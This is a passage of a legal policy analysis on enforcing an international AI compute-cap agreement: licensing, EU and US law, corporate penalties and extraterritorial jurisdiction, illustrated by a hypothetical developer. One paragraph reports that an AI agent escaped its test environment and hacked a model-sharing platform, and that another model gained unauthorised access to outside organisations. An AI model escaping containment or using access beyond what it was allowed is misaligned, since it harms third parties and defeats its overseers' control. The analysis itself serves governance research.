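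Quillon may want to appeal, for instance if the authority paused the run because of a log that turned out to be faulty. An Arvenian court can review the authority's decision, but it can't overrule the American and Chinese inspectors, and only governments can use the draft's dispute procedure. If the inspectors refuse a company's licence, the company therefore has nobody to appeal to, which might be unconstitutional in a country that guarantees access to a court. Arvenia could reduce the problem by requiring its authority to obtain written reasons for a refusal and to raise well-founded complaints with the agreement's Executive Council. The pause should stay in place during an appeal, because a court can compensate a company for a delay but can't undo a finished run.

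Finally, the limits will have to change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, but keeping it lower after that requires the Executive Council's agreement. If the head lowered the limit to 4 × 10²³ FLOP on the third day of Quillon's run, the licensed run would become illegal on the fifth day, when it passed that limit. The statute would need a rule for runs in progress, such as a duty to stop on receiving notice, with immunity for anything done before then.

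American courts might not enforce such a change unless a US agency adopted it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), which concerned the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, a federal appeals court held that decisions the treaty's parties made after ratification were not domestic law. But Congress can let a US official act quickly. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed the attorney general to temporarily ban a new drug, with criminal penalties for making it. An AI statute could similarly let the national authority turn each international change into an emergency regulation within a day or two.

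### What the laws in force already contain

The EU AI Act has more of these elements than any other law in force. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply in August 2025. All of these developers must document their models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

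| Element | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | No cap on training; breach of duties on documents and risk | No cap on training; breach of duties on publication and reporting |
| Mental element | Intent or negligence | None for most duties |
| Licence before training | None, though the largest models require notice to the Commission | None |
| Records | Technical file, including the computing used | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
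| Inspection | Demands for documents; access to the model and its source code | None |
| Penalties | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Reach abroad | Any developer that places a model on the EU market | No express rule |
| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | State courts |
| Updating thresholds | The Commission can amend them | A state agency advises and the legislature decides |

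For the first year, the European Commission could only talk to developers about their duties, but on 2 August 2026 it gained powers to enforce them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also make a developer's own promises legally binding, as competition authorities do. Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

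The office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

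The Act's limited scope is a weakness for anyone building an AI agreement on it. The Act applies to developers, wherever they are based, who are "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its definition of such models excludes those a developer is still using for research before release. A company that trained a huge model and kept it in-house could therefore argue that it had no obligations to the Commission, whereas under the MIRI draft the training itself would be the violation.

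A July 2026 amendment did not change this. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment, among other things, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 and clarified the AI Office's powers to inspect premises. But those powers are for supervising AI systems, the finished products, when the same company made the underlying model or the system is part of a very large online platform. They don't give the office a general right to enter a data centre and check what is being trained there.

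New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. It was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A decree under it requires risk management for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

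China comes closest to licensing. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules also exempt research and development that the public can't use, and they concern a model's output much more than its capabilities.

Quillon's run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under all of these laws. It is below the thresholds in California and South Korea, and in the EU the company would have only the basic duty to document the model, if it sold the model there.

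Other jurisdictions have less to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer, and found that only 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that most had set up institutions but were weaker on verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

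Legislators could borrow clauses on records, incident reports, turnover-based fines and adjustable thresholds from existing AI laws. The cap, the licence required before training, the inspection of what chips compute and the prison sentence for exceeding a limit would be new to AI law, although chemical weapons statutes contain versions of each.

### Free speech and the ban on research

A statute that forbids people to teach or publish a training method restricts speech, and American courts are very reluctant to let a government block publication in advance. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and whether it is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive*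 from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the case.

Encryption is a less encouraging precedent for the draft. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code, challenged the controls, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Machine learning resembles encryption more than bomb design, because thousands of people outside government already work on it and most have published.

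The best reply to a free-speech objection is that most of the draft doesn't restrict speech. Running 2,000 chips for three weeks is conduct, even if the result is a model that produces text, and a government can regulate it much as it regulates a chemical plant. The list of approved techniques also governs what a developer does in a large run, and leaves everyone free to write about other techniques. The bans on teaching and publishing are much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. They would probably face the same difficulty in Germany, where the constitution protects research without giving parliament an express power to limit it, and only another constitutional value, such as the protection of life, can outweigh it.

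If legislators left out the publication ban, the cap on computing would have to keep falling as methods improved, until it covered machines that ordinary people own. Even Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A cautious drafter would put the ban in a separate part of the statute, so that a court could strike it down without also striking down the cap on training.

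### Compensation for chips

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. Seizing Quillon's chips without a conviction would be similar. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States might have to buy chips this way. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, Quillon's 2,000 would cost about $62 million.

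Restricting how an owner uses its chips usually costs the government less than taking them. The Supreme Court held in 1887 that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. An owner under the draft could still sell its chips or use them to run existing models, so it would keep more than the brewer did. Whether the government would owe compensation is less certain if the technical body orders an owner to switch off chips whose use it cannot verify, because the order could last for years and the owner would have done nothing wrong.

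A law that places resident inspectors at AI companies could also be challenged as a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a law letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but said that governments may make reasonable safety inspections a condition of a licence. This is a good reason to build the AI statute around licences. Nuclear power is a useful precedent, since two government inspectors work permanently at each commercial plant in the United States.

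### Vague offences

The draft tells governments not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". That wording is too vague to safely support a prison sentence. American courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee what counts as a crime. The draft's definition of AI has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues admit that it may be too broad and might need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers.

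This objection mostly does not apply to a numerical limit, provided that the statute says how to count. For research, the statute could punish only work on a published list and give researchers a way to ask in advance whether their work is covered. The draft already includes an international division that answers such questions. If the statute protected anyone who relied on an answer in good faith, an honest researcher would have little to fear from an unclear boundary. The list would still always be somewhat behind the science.

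### Powers open to abuse

The agency that looks for illegal training runs would know where every large cluster is and what it computes. The agency could also interview researchers and follow their careers. A government might use these powers to watch its critics, or grant licences to companies that support it and send inspectors to those that don't. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

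That comparison will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is close, and it gives even them no reason to reject safeguards. Several safeguards would barely weaken enforcement. The statute could limit the agency to chips, training runs and listed research, and forbid it to share what it learns with the police or tax office except as evidence of an offence under the statute. It could also require a judge's approval for searches outside licensed sites, and require the agency to publish how many licences it refuses, and to whom. The powers could expire after a few years unless parliament renewed them, although other parties to the agreement would then worry that Arvenia might let its statute lapse.

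The American and Chinese inspectors are also a partial safeguard, since Arvenia's government could not approve a friendly company's run without them. But either country could abuse this power by blocking runs by its own companies' competitors, and the draft would not require it to give a reason.

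## How can a company be punished, and what penalty would deter it?

Quillon's technical director told an engineer to let the training run continue past its licensed limit. Arvenia can prosecute both of them, but the model belongs to the company, and a company has no mind to intend a crime. To convict Quillon, Arvenia needs a legal rule about whose acts and knowledge count as the company's, and countries have chosen very different rules.

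### When a crime counts as the company's

The rule in American federal law is among the broadest. A company is guilty if any employee commits a crime while doing their job and intends, at least partly, to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates, and later courts applied it even where the employee had disobeyed instructions. Quillon would therefore be guilty even if the engineer had acted alone to improve its model. A good compliance programme is no defence, but prosecutors can choose whether to charge, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* lists a company's cooperation and its history of misconduct among the factors they should consider.

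British law was much narrower until recently, because prosecutors had to show that the company's "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In a large company even the chief executive might not qualify, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes from 29 June 2026. A company now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the organisation. Quillon's technical director would almost certainly count, but the engineer would not. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by July 2026, so it is unclear how courts will interpret "substantial part".

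Britain also has "failure to prevent" offences for bribery (2010), helping others evade tax (2017) and fraud (2025). The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024) explains that a large organisation is guilty of the newest one if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, even if no manager knew. The organisation has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The fine has no upper limit. Under a similar offence for AI developers, reasonable procedures might include software that halts every run at its licensed FLOP, and a rule that nobody on the project can override it.

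This kind of offence suits AI companies because it gives them a reason to install such controls before anything goes wrong. But the evidence that it changes conduct is mostly opinion. The Home Office cites a parliamentary committee which reported in 2019 that the bribery offence "is regarded as particularly effective". It estimated that the fraud offence would cost £874 million over ten years and gave no figure for the benefits. Prosecutions are rare. The tax authority brought its first case under the 2017 offence in August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and another firm, Trowers & Hamlins (2026), found no reported case under the fraud offence nearly a year after it took effect. There may be few cases because companies prevented these crimes or because nobody looked hard enough for them.

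British courts often convict companies of offences that do not require proof of intent. The Home Office counted more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, mainly for environmental, trading and safety offences of this kind. Arvenia could likewise make a company liable for exceeding its licence, whatever the reason.

German law does not convict companies, because it holds that only individuals can be guilty. Instead, it fines them through administrative proceedings when a manager commits an offence or fails to supervise staff. These fines can still be large. In 2018 Volkswagen paid €1 billion over its rigged diesel engines: €5 million as punishment, the maximum for negligent supervision, and €995 million to take away the company's estimated gain.

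An AI agreement therefore can't require every party to convict companies. It would have to let each party choose between criminal and administrative penalties, as the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention does, and decide whose conduct counts as the company's. But it can still set a lower limit on the maximum fine. A 2024 EU directive on sanctions violations allows criminal or administrative fines, but requires the maximum for the most serious offences to be at least 5 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover or €40 million.

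### Cadence Design Systems

Cadence, based in San Jose, sells software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled items without a licence. The university had used American parts in supercomputers believed to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the listing the same day.

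Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports up to September 2020. Three months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China hid the real customer from the compliance staff, and the salespeople earned commission on the sales.

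In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) put the gain at $45.3 million, based mostly on sales revenue, which capped the fine at twice that sum. A 20 per cent discount for partial cooperation reduced the fine to $72.5 million, and Cadence also forfeited the $45.3 million. The Commerce Department imposed a separate civil penalty of $95 million, but each agency gave credit for some of what Cadence paid the other. Cadence paid $140.6 million in total, according to its annual report note *Commitments and Contingencies*. That is 3.1 times the illegal sales, but only about 3 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue.

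The agreement also put Cadence on probation for three years, and the Commerce Department required two internal audits of Cadence's export controls, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*. The company was the only defendant in the case.

### Lafarge

Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying the armed groups around it. In 2022 the company and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to support Islamic State and the al-Nusrah Front. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*, the two companies paid these groups about $5.9 million and made $70.3 million in sales. The penalty was $777.8 million, 9.7 times the $80.5 million that everyone in the scheme, including the armed groups, had gained.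 Lafarge had not reported the payments, and neither had the competitor that bought it in 2015.

A Paris court then tried Lafarge and eight people over many of the same payments, and convicted them all on 13 April 2026. The court explained that the defendants needed only to know where the money was going, not to share the groups' ideology (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *16e chambre correctionnelle*, 2026). It rejected their claim of extortion because the company's emails showed no sign of it. It fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum under French law for financing terrorism, and imposed a further fine of €4.57 million for breaching sanctions, owed jointly by Lafarge and four former executives. Together the French fines are less than 1 per cent of the American penalty.

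The French court was far harder on the executives. It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison and confiscated €2.5 million from him. His deputy Christian Herrault received five years, and both went to jail that day. All the defendants have appealed, so the judgment is not final. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026) records that the appeal court released the two men under supervision in May because that was enough to make sure they would appear at the new trial.

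A Syrian news site and *Le Monde*, not inspectors, brought the payments to light in 2016. Two campaign groups and eleven former employees then filed the complaint that led to the trial. An AI agreement would probably rely on insiders too, at least to detect training runs outside declared data centres.

### How large a fine would have to be

In the standard economic model of crime, which Gary Becker published in 1968, a company breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. So a fine deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance that the company pays it, exceeds the gain.

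A developer much bigger than Quillon might have a turnover of €40 billion a year. The EU AI Act's top fine for general-purpose models, 3 per cent of turnover, would cost it €1.2 billion. If the authorities catch one illegal run in five, the expected cost is €240 million.

Nobody knows what a forbidden model would earn. Suppose it brings in €4 billion more profit over its life than the best model the company could have trained legally. That gain equals a tenth of one year's turnover, and the expected fine is only 6 per cent of the gain. Even certain detection would not deter this company, because it could pay the €1.2 billion fine and keep €2.8 billion.

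| Extra profit from the forbidden model | Fine needed if the authorities catch one run in five | Fine needed if they catch four in five |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €1 billion (2.5% of turnover) | €250 million (0.6%) |
| €1 billion | €5 billion (12.5%) | €1.25 billion (3.1%) |
| €4 billion | €20 billion (50%) | €5 billion (12.5%) |
| €20 billion | €100 billion (250%) | €25 billion (62.5%) |

These calculations assume that the company cares only about money, judges the odds correctly, pays as soon as the authorities catch it and keeps the profit. Some of these assumptions make fines look too weak, since a convicted company may also lose customers and its directors may fear prison. Others make fines look too strong, because if the company pays eight years late and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a €240 million fine deters it only as much as an immediate fine of about €112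 million. Fines also work poorly on a start-up that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

The table suggests that better detection would deter companies more than a higher percentage in the statute. Research on other corporate crime supports this. A 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies, but better results where regulators combined several measures, including inspections.

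### Taking the profit and the model

Confiscating the gain reduces the fine needed, but only by the amount of the gain. A company that only has to hand back its profit when caught loses nothing by trying. If *p* is the chance of detection, the fine on top of confiscation must exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the chance is one in five, the fine must be more than four times the gain, or €16 billion for the developer with €4 billion at stake. The American formula that applied to Cadence, forfeiture plus a fine of up to twice the gain, deters only if the chance of detection is above one in three. A penalty of 9.7 times the gain, as in Lafarge's case, would deter if the chance were slightly more than one in ten.

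An order to destroy the model, which Arvenia's statute would allow, matters more to an AI company. The US Federal Trade Commission has imposed such orders on smaller firms. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Such an order removes future profits without anyone having to estimate them. But an inspector can't be sure that no copy is left, and the staff still remember what they learned.

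### Licences, chips, monitors and prison

Revoking a developer's licence to train would cost it far more than most fines, but governments hesitate to close a company that many others depend on. When the bank Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 to helping Americans evade tax, its US regulators let it keep its licences. A temporary ban on large training runs, lasting perhaps a year, would be easier to impose, because the developer could keep selling its existing models and its customers would lose nothing immediately.

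Cutting off a company's chips can work quickly. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. By July it had replaced its board, paid another $1 billion and accepted an outside compliance team. The threat is weaker against a developer that already owns enough chips for the forbidden run, though it will want new ones as those age.

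A monitor is an outsider whom a court or prosecutor installs in a company to check that it reforms. It is hard to tell whether monitors change companies' conduct, because their reports are usually secret. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to release a monitor's report on HSBC, which had settled charges over money laundering. According to guidance summarised on the legal site Mondaq, British prosecutors no longer presume that a settlement needs a monitor, and instead ask whether one would be fair and proportionate. A monitor at an AI company could at least check how much computing each run used, because the logs record it, but would need engineers as well as lawyers.

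A statute could also make a named executive certify every quarter that no run exceeded its licence. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, with up to twenty years in prison for wilfully signing a false statement. The first chief executive to stand trial under that law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though his company had overstated its earnings by billions. A signature does not prove that the signer knew the statement was false, but it makes it harder to argue later that nobody was responsible, and a careful executive will ask questions before signing.

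Prison is the one penalty that a company can't take on for an executive. The best evidence that it deters comes from price-fixing. US antitrust officials have said that some international cartels kept their schemes out of the American market because their members feared jail there. These officials had an interest in saying so, and nobody can count the cartels that never formed. Still, prison fits the AI problem better than fines do, because the profit from a forbidden model would go mostly to shareholders, while the director who approved the training run would risk years in prison. The threat works only if directors think a conviction is likely, and it is weakened by long cases like Lafarge's, where the first prison sentences came more than eleven years after the payments.

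### Subsidiaries and shell companies

Quillon could set up a subsidiary, Quillon Compute, that owns nothing and rents its chips. The subsidiary could train the forbidden model, give the model to Quillon, and go bankrupt when it is fined. In most countries, a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's crime merely because it owns the shares.

Prosecutors got round this in the Cadence and Lafarge cases. Cadence accepted responsibility for what its Chinese subsidiary had done, and some of its own staff had known that the customer was an alias for the university. The Paris court held Lafarge liable because the parent had involved itself in running the Syrian business. The law firm Gide calls this approach expansive in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026). The danger is that a parent might respond by taking care not to know what its subsidiaries are doing.

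A failure-to-prevent offence removes that advantage if the statute counts a subsidiary as an associated person, because the parent then has to show that it supervised the subsidiary. The statute can also base fines on the whole group's turnover. EU competition law does this, and presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. A fine is almost useless against a shell company whose real owner is hidden. The licensing authority could refuse to license a cluster until it knows who owns the operator and who will receive the model. A court could also order any company that ends up with the model file to destroy it.

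### Settlements without a conviction

Many corporate cases never reach a verdict. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and drop it after some years if the company pays, reforms and doesn't break the law again. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge. Under a US policy of March 2026, a company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can avoid prosecution, penalties and a monitor unless there are aggravating circumstances, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. The 2025 policy it is based on still made such companies give up their profits from the misconduct.

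The main argument for leniency is that it brings out crimes investigators would have missed. Ultra Electronics, a British manufacturer, reported suspected bribery in Algeria in 2018. In May 2026 a judge approved its settlement, which requires it to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs and to report to prosecutors for three years, according to the New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026). Settlements also spare employees who did nothing wrong. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, with about 28,000 staff in the United States, collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. Its collapse may have been unusual, though. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction.

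Leniency would probably bring in few reports of the most valuable forbidden models. Suppose the board of the €40 billion developer discovers an illegal run that nobody else knows about. If the company reports the run, it pays no fine but must destroy the model. If it keeps quiet, it has a one-in-five chance of losing the model and paying €1.2 billion. On those figures, the company is better off reporting only if the model is worth less than €300 million. Leniency might therefore produce many reports of small overruns but no reports of the runs that the agreement exists to prevent.

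Boeing's case shows how a settlement can fail. In January 2021 Boeing settled a fraud charge connected with two crashes of its 737 MAX, which had killed 346 people. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the government settled with it again, without a conviction.

Under an AI agreement, other governments would also need to know whether a settlement was real enforcement or a favour to a national champion. The agreement could let each government choose between trial and settlement, but require it to publish the facts the company admitted and to have the model destroyed either way.

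## When may a state apply its AI rules to firms and cloud customers abroad?

Arvenia's penalties work best if Quillon, its staff and its chips are all in Arvenia. But Quillon could hire an engineer who lives in a second country, Belmora, and have her train the model on rented chips in a third, Corvia. Arvenia's options then depend on two separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules about the training run, and several states may hold it at once. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to act on those rules, for instance by arresting someone or seizing a server, and no state may use it inside another state without the other's consent.

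Arvenia's parliament may therefore make it a crime for an Arvenian company to exceed the training limit anywhere in the world, but Arvenian police may not enter the data centre in Corvia. They probably may not log in from Arvenia to halt the run either. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

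Arvenia can, however, order Quillon at its head office to stop the run, and fine it there if it refuses. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 likewise obliges cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data is stored on a server abroad. States that regulate conduct abroad nearly always do so by putting pressure on someone or something within their reach.

### The *Lotus* judgment and the accepted grounds

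In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if it could point to a rule of international law that allowed it to.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote, after the judges split six to six. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but may apply its law to conduct abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkey had arrested the officer in its own port, and the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated much like Turkish territory.

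Few governments now accept a literal reading of the judgment, which would let any country legislate for the whole world, and later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea. In practice, a state that regulates conduct abroad has to show a real connection to that conduct, and lawyers usually list five kinds of connection.

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. If a crime starts in one country and ends in another, both may prosecute. Under the effects principle, a state may also regulate conduct wholly abroad that causes substantial harm at home. American courts applied this principle to foreign cartels from 1945, over British protests, and the EU's highest court accepted a version of it in a 2017 case involving the chipmaker Intel. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The protective principle covers threats to the state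 itself, such as spying or forging its currency. Universality lets any state prosecute a few crimes, including piracy and genocide, even if it has no connection to them.

Suppose Arvenia, Belmora and Corvia all ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A fourth country, Dravia, has no part in Quillon's run but fears the model.

| Country | Connection with the run | Ground for applying its law | What it can do without help |
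|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia | Quillon has its head office there, and its managers ordered the run | Nationality, territory | Fine Quillon, arrest the managers |
| Belmora | The engineer is a citizen and sends the commands from her home | Territory, nationality | Arrest the engineer, seize her laptop |
| Corvia | The chips do the computing there | Territory | Switch off the chips, copy the logs, punish the data centre's operator |
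| Dravia | None yet | Effects or protection, both doubtful | Restrict its own market and exports |

Dravia's claim is weak because a model that nobody has used hasn't yet harmed anyone there. The protective principle fits Dravia's fear better, but states have applied it to only a few kinds of threat. If Dravia may punish foreign research because it considers the research dangerous, another government could claim the same right to punish foreign work on encryption or journalism. The universality principle doesn't help either, since no treaty makes building AI an international crime.

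The other three countries all have good claims, and the overlap creates problems. Only Corvia can stop the run quickly, but it may know nothing about Quillon. Arvenia knows the company but can't see the logs. The engineer could face trial in all three countries, because the rule against trying a person twice usually applies only within one legal system. The countries' orders could also conflict if, for example, Corvia told the data centre to preserve the model as evidence while Arvenia told Quillon to destroy every copy.

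### Control through the product

The United States regulates firms with which it has no such connection, by attaching its rules to the goods they handle. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls that follow American goods wherever they go. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover some goods that have never been in the United States.

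Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a designer in Singapore, which wants to sell it to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS would first check the chip's performance. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are on its control list, and an H100 has more than three times that. BIS would then check how the chip was made. The rule applies if either the chip or the factory's main equipment is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip meets this test, because designers use American design software and foundries use American machines.

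Whether the rule applies also depends on where the chip is going. For advanced computing chips, it can now apply to any destination in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November when it repealed most of an older rule.

All this makes the chip subject to American law. Most sales of such chips still need no licence, but this one does because of the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the unit receiving them is elsewhere. The Singaporean designer must therefore apply to the US government for a licence to sell the Taiwanese chip to this buyer in Malaysia.

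American officials can't search the foundry, but they can cut it off from American machines and spare parts. When the United States extended the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months. Seagate, a disk-drive maker run from California, concluded that the rule didn't cover its foreign-made drives and kept selling to Huawei after its two rivals had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

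BIS widened the approach again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), chiefly to cover more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new and eight revised entries on the control list. But BIS exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, several of which had their own controls. This exemption is a useful model for an AI agreement, since a country that regulates its own firms properly would have less reason to fear American regulation of them.

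The product rule can't recall chips that foreign buyers already own, and it doesn't apply to chips made entirely without American technology. China has a strong reason to develop such chips, and every extension of the rule strengthens that reason.

### Control through the market

The European Union applies its rules to products placed on its market, so the AI Act covers foreign developers that place a general-purpose model there. These developers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU to keep the required documents and deal with regulators. For finished AI systems, the Act also covers foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. If an employer in Lyon sends job applications to a contractor in Arvenia, and the contractor returns a ranking made by an AI system, the Act covers the contractor.

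This provokes fewer objections than the product rule, because the developer chose to do business in Europe and can leave. But the EU can't use it against a developer that keeps its model off the European market. Fines are also hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

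Under an AI agreement, each party could close its market to any developer that exceeded the training limit anywhere. Losing customers in forty countries would matter a great deal to a company that had spent billions on a model, but much less to a developer working for its own government.

### Control through computing services: the November 2026 rule

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them abroad. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing.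 One Singaporean company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

BIS first addressed chip rental in January 2026, when it required some applicants for chip licences to list remote users linked to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. It went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. This is an interim final rule, so it applies at once, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to its press release, BIS (2026) issued the rule but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule calls ordinary AI chips "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

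The rule is a unilateral American control and does not enforce a treaty. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that the supplier knows will give certain customers a large amount of computing. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counted more than twenty embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide each application on its merits, with no general presumption of refusal.

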